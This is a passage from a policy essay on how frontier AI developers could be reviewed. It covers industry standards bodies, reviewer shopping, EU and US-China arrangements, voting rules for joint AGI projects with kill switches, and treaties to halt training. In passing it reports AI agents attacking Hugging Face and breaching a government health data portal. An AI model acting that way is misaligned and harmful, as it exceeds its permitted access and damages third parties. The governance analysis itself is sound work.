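A review body funded by AI developers could face the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies that issued the bonds they rated. Those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts by giving public members more board seats than the industry has, but public members can acquire interests of their own. Nguyen and colleagues propose funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside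 the industry. Developers could still pay for shared testing equipment, which would give them less influence over what counts as safe than funding the standards would.

Reviewers now usually get access to models only with the developer's consent, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The three authors want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that a company can't withdraw either after a bad report. They also want that access to cover models that developers use only internally. Such access would have mattered in July, when the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. A body that saw models only in the 30 days before release would have had no reason to examine it.

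Secrecy is a harder problem for a body that reviews AI developers than for FINRA, because testing AI models could reveal how to make a weapon. A body that tested every leading developer's unreleased models would be one of the most valuable targets for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took over the testing to protect it, the public might learn almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting three levels of disclosure at the start: public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

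They also warn that nobody has settled how to measure these capabilities. A certificate for one version of a model may mean little a month later, after the developer has changed it, so they would rather certify the developer's process and keep monitoring it. This would suit internal tests better than a single examination before release would, but it would also make the reviewer more dependent on the developer's records.

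### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House drafted an executive order to create a body run jointly by government and industry. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

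The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body. The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and are still using FINRA as the model, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not seem to have launched it or published any rules on who would vote and how.

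李 describes plans for SAFA to support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting accidents, define what companies must do to keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Accreditation would be useful because, under the White House Accord, six companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, and nobody is responsible for deciding which auditors are qualified. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would share that work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models.

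Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, though the working group had not contacted everyone on its list. Either would bring expertise, but METR assesses two of the founders, and Christiano would be helping to set standards for a company whose safety decisions he already oversees.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned |
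|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to take part? | Yes, by law | Not at first; later, to release a model in the US | Membership rules undecided |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The SEC is the model; details open | No government body |
| What does it examine? | Firms' conduct and records | Models, up to 30 days before release | Undecided whether it will test models |
| What if a company refuses? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no release in the US | No known penalty |

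Without the SEC's role, SAFA would resemble a trade association more than FINRA. It could still do some good, because the three companies know more than any legislature about how their tests fail, and a common format for accident reports would help every reviewer. But a founding company that expected a bad result could leave, and the others could only complain.

### Meta's objection and antitrust law

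Meta would probably be outside the first round of assessments, along with many developers that publish their models' weights. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to such competitors, and that fear is reasonable even if the founders mean well. If SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply for models that run on their own servers, but developers that publish weights could not. The risk might justify such a rule, but the companies that wrote it would also gain from it.

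American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement between AI developers to delay new models could be seen as doing that. Safety is not a complete defence. In 1980 the makers of steel conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wires in buildings, learned that a fire safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel company that had organised much of the campaign was not immune from an antitrust suit, even though many governments copied the code into law.

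Official status doesn't remove the antitrust risk either. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a state board run by competitors is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. FINRA is less exposed to antitrust suits because the SEC approves its rules. SAFA would have no such protection unless Congress granted it, but it could ask the Justice Department in advance whether the department intended to object to its plans.

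SAFA's voting rules could reduce both the legal risk and the grounds for suspicion. If its board had four members from developers and five from outside the industry, the developers would need one outside vote for a simple majority. They would need two if loosening a standard required six votes. Company representatives should not vote on their own company's model or on a rival's, since a company gains when a rival's model is wrongly blocked. Developers outside SAFA should be able to see its standards and appeal its decisions to someone independent.

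### State laws on outside review

In 2026 California passed two laws on outside reviewers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry and independence standards for AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law. A registry keeps out the worst auditors, but it doesn't by itself determine which auditor examines which company.

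Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November would go further. These are still proposals. The state would set basic safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Including training would close the gap in Hassabis's plan. In an emergency, the state could block a model by ordering its immediate shutdown, and the independent testers would supply evidence for that decision. The state could also limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

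New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on a public office instead of private auditors. The office, within the state's financial regulator, will assess the largest developers and publish yearly reports. A developer can't replace it with a more lenient reviewer. But the office doesn't license models, so a critical report would not by itself delay a release.

### Shopping for a reviewer

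Medical researchers in the United States can sometimes choose who reviews them, as can the makers of medical devices in Europe. A review board has to approve most research on people, and some boards are businesses that charge for the service. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results of an undercover test of these commercial boards. Its investigators invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then sent three boards a plan for testing the gel on patients. Two rejected the plan as too risky. The third approved it and recorded in its minutes that the gel was probably safe. A real company would have needed only one approval, though three boards are too few to show how common such approvals are.

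With the error rates used earlier, a developer that can try three independent reviewers and hide the refusals will get an unsafe model approved 49 per cent of the time, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before. With five reviewers, it will succeed 67 per cent of the time.

Disclosing every rejection would help, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the rejections will be far too confident that a model is safe. In the earlier voting example, one approval raises the odds that a model is safe from 9:1 to 36:1. If two other reviewers have rejected the model, as in the test of the medical boards, the odds are only 2.25:1.

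The FDA considered a rule of this kind for medical research in 2002 and dropped it in 2006, partly because it had seen little evidence that researchers were shopping for favorable boards. But such evidence is hard to find when nobody has to report a rejection. One drawback of the rule is that a second reviewer may defer to the first, unless it records a provisional decision before reading the first reviewer's report.

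Assigning reviewers would remove the choice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for one kind of pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For about half the factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

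The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors, pooling their fees or repeating measurements. Smoke is also much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. Even so, this is better evidence than there is for most proposals about AI auditors, and a state that already keeps a registry could copy the system. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and the state would draw an auditor by lot from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest.

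Companies would probably resist losing the choice of auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain investments. The final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers still choose who rates them. An AI developer could object, with more reason than an issuer, that a randomly drawn auditor might know little about its systems. Letting the developer reject one auditor without giving a reason would avoid the worst mismatches and still prevent it from choosing its own auditor.

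### Two companies and one release

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried reviewing OpenAI's models jointly. Microsoft uses these models in its own products, and the two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of the most capable ones. In principle, each company could check the other.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without waiting for the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, reports that around the same time he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

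The India test was small, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone. Microsoft already had the model, so it could start without the board's cooperation. Both companies also wanted GPT-4 in use quickly, which made the second company a poor check on the first. OpenAI could have kept the model from Microsoft until the board had recorded its approval. The joint board could have sent each decision directly to both companies' directors, so Toner would not have had to ask for the paperwork. Even with both steps, the companies would still have wanted an early launch, so the board would also have needed a few members who gained nothing from one.

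## How could review work across several countries?

Microsoft and OpenAI are both American companies, so the US government could have required them to respect their joint board. No government has that authority over reviewers in different countries. A company that sells its model worldwide already answers to several national reviewers, each of which can reach its own verdict. Several countries could also build a model together and share control of it. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, though governments have run joint satellite and uranium projects.

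### When regulators disagree about the same model

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the model's second crash in five months. China grounded the plane the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US cleared it to fly again in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023. Regulators could disagree for that long because each could keep the plane out of its own airspace.

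A regulator can do much the same with a model that runs only on its developer's servers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes, and people elsewhere kept using it.

In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still download and run it. If one country lets a developer publish a model's weights, every other country is affected and cannot undo the release.

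A country with permissive rules can also expose other countries to a model that stays on its developer's servers. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Banning the sale of the model in Australia would not have kept the agent out of the portal.

The strictest large market sometimes sets the standard for every country, because a developer may find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere than to maintain two versions. The government of the country where the servers are located can also order the developer to switch them off. A small country with no servers has neither kind of influence.

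### The unilateralist's curse

If one approval is enough, the most optimistic reviewer decides, and that reviewer is often wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take a step that affects them all. Even if every member wants only the common good, the group will take the step too often, because a single member who overestimates its benefits can take it alone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate wins and may well pay too much.

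Suppose publishing a model's weights would have a value of −1, where anything below zero means harm. Each country's regulator estimates that value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and approves publication if its estimate is above zero. One regulator then approves by mistake 15.9 per cent of the time. If *n* regulators err independently and any one of them can approve, the chance of publication is:

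1 − (1 − 0.159)ⁿ

| Regulators | Chance that at least one approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

If three of the five regulators had to approve, the chance would be only 3 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be reluctant to act alone. They can pool their evidence, defer to the majority, or each apply a higher standard. In the example, the five regulators could cut the chance of harmful publication back to 16 per cent if each approved only when its estimate exceeded about 0.83. They would still let through more than 98 per cent of models whose true value was +1, because at least one of the five would almost always approve. But this works only if all five adopt the higher threshold.

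The calculation probably overstates how often regulators would differ, since they would read much the same safety case and make some of the same mistakes. It also assumes they want the same thing. A government whose leading developer hopes to spread its model worldwide has its own reasons to approve the model, and an appeal to conformity is unlikely to restrain it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history does not clearly support their principle. Many advances came from people who ignored the consensus of their time. This objection is weaker for model weights than for ideas, because nobody can recall published weights the way later scientists can refute a bad idea.

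Giving every country a veto would create the opposite problem. With the same errors, at least one of five regulators would block a model worth +1 about 58 per cent of the time. The developer's home country is usually the only one able to prevent publication, so a better rule would be for it to wait until a majority of partner regulators have approved the model before allowing publication.

Since 2019, through Project Orbis, the FDA has reviewed some cancer drugs at the same time as drug regulators in countries such as Australia and Canada. They discuss the evidence together, and each then decides for its own country. AI regulators could review most releases this way and require a joint vote only before a developer publishes a model's weights.

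### Who decides in the European Union

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, is the sole enforcer of the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models across all 27 member countries. It supervises the models' developers through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

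The Commission takes advice from the AI Board, which has one representative from each member country, and from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission then informs the Board and decides whether to investigate.

When these bodies disagree, the Commission decides. Suppose the panel sent an alert about the model in the invented case, the Board's members were divided, and the AI Office accepted the company's assurance that the copied file was harmless. The model would stay on sale, because neither the panel nor the Board can order a test or a recall. Developers don't need the Commission's consent to release a model.

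A single decision-maker prevents deadlock. But the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so it may have reasons to ignore an alert. The EU could require the AI Office to open an evaluation after every alert unless it publishes its reasons for refusing within two weeks.

National authorities supervise most products that companies build on these models, and the EU also has a procedure for resolving their disagreements. A country that restricts a risky AI product informs the others. If another country objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every member country must act against the product. If not, the first country must lift its restriction. The whole EU therefore follows one decision. By contrast, the 737 MAX returned to service in China about two years later than in the United States.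 The EU can do this because its members have accepted common laws and a common court.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to far less. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither defines an incident or gives a date for opening the channel.

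Officials planned the next exchange for November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

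VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. As of early December, neither government seems to have published shared testing methods or rules for the incident channel.

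So far, the dialogue has produced more talks, a promised channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. None of these lets either country review the other's models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents, such as an agent breaking into computers in the other country, were bad enough to pass on.

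Even a working channel between governments could give only as much warning as the company gives its own government. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, an American official could not have explained the attack to Beijing during that week. A late message might still keep China from mistaking a company's accident for an attack by the US government.

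Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be about as much as relations between the two countries allow. He says cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Counting votes in a shared project

Countries that own a model together can't each set their own rule for it, because they share one set of weights. International bodies have divided votes among member countries in several ways.

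| Body | Who has votes | What a major decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Every country has one | Two thirds of those voting | Just over a third of those voting |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries have one each | Nine votes and no veto | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven members |
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 35 countries have one each | Usually a simple majority of those voting | Half of those voting |
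| Intelsat, from 1964 | Members vote in proportion to their investment | The largest member's share plus 12.5 percentage points | The largest member, or enough of the others together |
| Council of the EU | 27 countries, counted by number and by population | 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population | 13 countries, or at least four with more than 35 per cent of the population |

One vote per country is simple, but countries that contribute nothing to an AI project could outvote those that pay for it and house its computers. Countries that could build a frontier model alone would probably do so instead of joining.

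A veto would reassure those countries. As with the Iran snapback, what happens by default when countries disagree would determine whether one country could use its veto to stop training or to keep it going.

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and gives advanced nuclear countries seats on its board but no vetoes. The outgoing board designates 13 members of the next one, largely for their nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had breached its obligations. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it.

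But the IAEA's board relies on the Security Council for serious penalties, and the Council's permanent members can veto them. The board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. An AI project could similarly let a majority establish the facts, such as whether a member had trained a model in secret, but its members would need to agree on the penalties beforehand.

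Intelsat built and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. The American company in it began with about 61 per cent of the votes, so it could block any decision but needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent to pass a major one. The members later negotiated a permanent agreement, in force from 1973, that capped each member's vote at 40 per cent.

The EU's double majority protects both small and large countries. A law needs the support of at least 15 countries, so the large ones can't pass it alone, and those countries must have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so the small ones can't either. A group that blocks a law on population grounds must have at least four members. Otherwise Germany, France and Italy could block any law by themselves, because nearly half of the EU's people live there.

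### Why a fifth of the votes may be worth nothing

Suppose three countries own a project and hold 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the votes. One way to measure each country's power is to count the winning groups that would lose if it left. The lawyer John Banzhaf popularised this measure in the 1960s.

| Votes needed | Smallest winning groups | Power of the countries with 45, 35 and 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
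| More than 50% | Any two countries | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 60% | The largest country and either of the others | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 70% | The two largest countries | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 85% | All three countries | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Under a simple majority, any two of the three countries can pass a measure, so all three have equal power despite their unequal shares of the votes. If the threshold is 70 per cent, the country with a fifth of the votes can't affect the result. The two largest can pass a measure without it, and neither of them can pass one with only its support. Also requiring two of the three countries to agree wouldn't give it any influence, because the two largest already meet that condition.

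A country can have a vote that never changes the result. This happened to Luxembourg in the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1973, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Most decisions on the Commission's proposals required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because their votes always added up to an even number.

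The threshold also determines who can stop a training run. If the three countries need 70 per cent to continue the run, either of the two largest can halt it, but if they need 70 per cent to halt it, both of the largest have to agree. Before paying for a share, a country should work out which groups can start, stop and restart training.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The research organisation Forethought has proposed an international project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer precedent than the wartime Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, although its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

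The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that comply with the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would follow ownership, except that shares bought by companies would carry no votes.

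The United States would own 52 per cent, so nothing could pass without its agreement. It could decide most questions alone, because they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need "a ⅔ majority and agreement from ⅔ of founding members", so at least six of the nine founders would have to agree.

The draft treaty leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes. That omission could remove the main limit on American power. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. That would be just enough for it to make every major decision alone.

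Every founding country's leader would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, apparently so that any of them could halt work. Forethought does not list restarting among the major decisions, so the United States could presumably order a restart by simple majority. If New Zealand halted a training run, the United States could restart it an hour later and New Zealand could halt it again. The treaty could prevent this by letting one founder order a short pause, requiring three founders to extend it, and requiring six to agree before work restarts after an extended pause.

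The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require six of the nine founders. A member that left would therefore not take a usable model with it. But if four founders left together, the remaining five could not decrypt the stored weights either.

The United States is the hardest case, because half of the project's computing power would be on its territory. The kill switches are supposed to stop it from taking over the project's data centres, but they might fail if American engineers disconnected them first. Encryption protects weights better in storage than in use, because a running model normally needs decrypted weights somewhere in the machine.

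### A treaty to stop training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, and wants countries to agree not to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft of such an agreement. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

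These limits are very strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have been illegal under them. Forethought's draft treaty requires approval only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's upper limit. MIRI would also require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility.

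Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China be "the initial members of an Executive Council which governs the agreement". They want few decision-makers so that the council can change the rules quickly. But with only two members, any voting rule that requires a majority gives each member a veto.

The treaty itself would ban the largest training runs, so nobody would have to order a halt. Both countries would have to agree to lift the ban, so a deadlock would leave it in place. Scher and colleagues would accept that, since they think a safe restart may be decades away. But a deadlock could also keep the council from tightening the limits, and as algorithms improve, developers will be able to train more dangerous models below them. The treaty could let either country lower a limit for 90 days while the two negotiated.

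A country that left MIRI's agreement would have no joint model to take with it, but it would keep its researchers and any chips on its territory. It could start training immediately, and the other countries would need time to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and would like to build controls into them.

### When the technology gets out

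Any country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The plutonium came from a reactor that IAEA inspectors had monitored until North Korea expelled them. A treaty could require a departing country to delete its copy of an AI model, but inspectors could never be sure that they had found every copy.

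The technology can also leak even if no member leaves. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together. A. Q. Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took designs for its centrifuges to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* worries that a joint AI project could leak in the same way, and suspects that this risk might be enough to make the idea undesirable.

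Urenco now limits what host countries can learn. Its American plant runs its centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", so the United States gets the enriched uranium but not the designs. An AI project could likewise let its members use a model through the project's servers without giving any of them the weights. But researchers who left would still know how the project had trained the model.

### Would governments accept binding review?

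Sceptics think no powerful government will let foreigners decide what it may build. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and no country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

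Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, that it would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, and that inspections could expose secrets.

Governments can also abandon limits they once accepted. In 2019, the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

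Supporters of a treaty can reply that rivals have accepted intrusive checks when each could check the other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years of the treaty taking effect in June 1988. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have given up the right to refuse challenge inspections.

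But those inspectors checked facts that the treaties had defined in advance, such as how many missiles left a factory. No Soviet official voted on whether an American missile was safe enough to deploy. Arms control is therefore good evidence that governments may let foreigners count AI chips or confirm that a training run has stopped, but weak evidence that they would let foreigners approve their models.

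Those narrower checks could still make national review easier. An American reviewer who wanted to wait for an explanation of the copied file would have a stronger case if inspectors had confirmed that the Chinese rival had also paused. The United States could accept those inspections and still decide when its developer could resume. Governments would have to build the equipment and train the inspectors before such a dispute arose, because a company that is only a few months ahead will not wait years for them.
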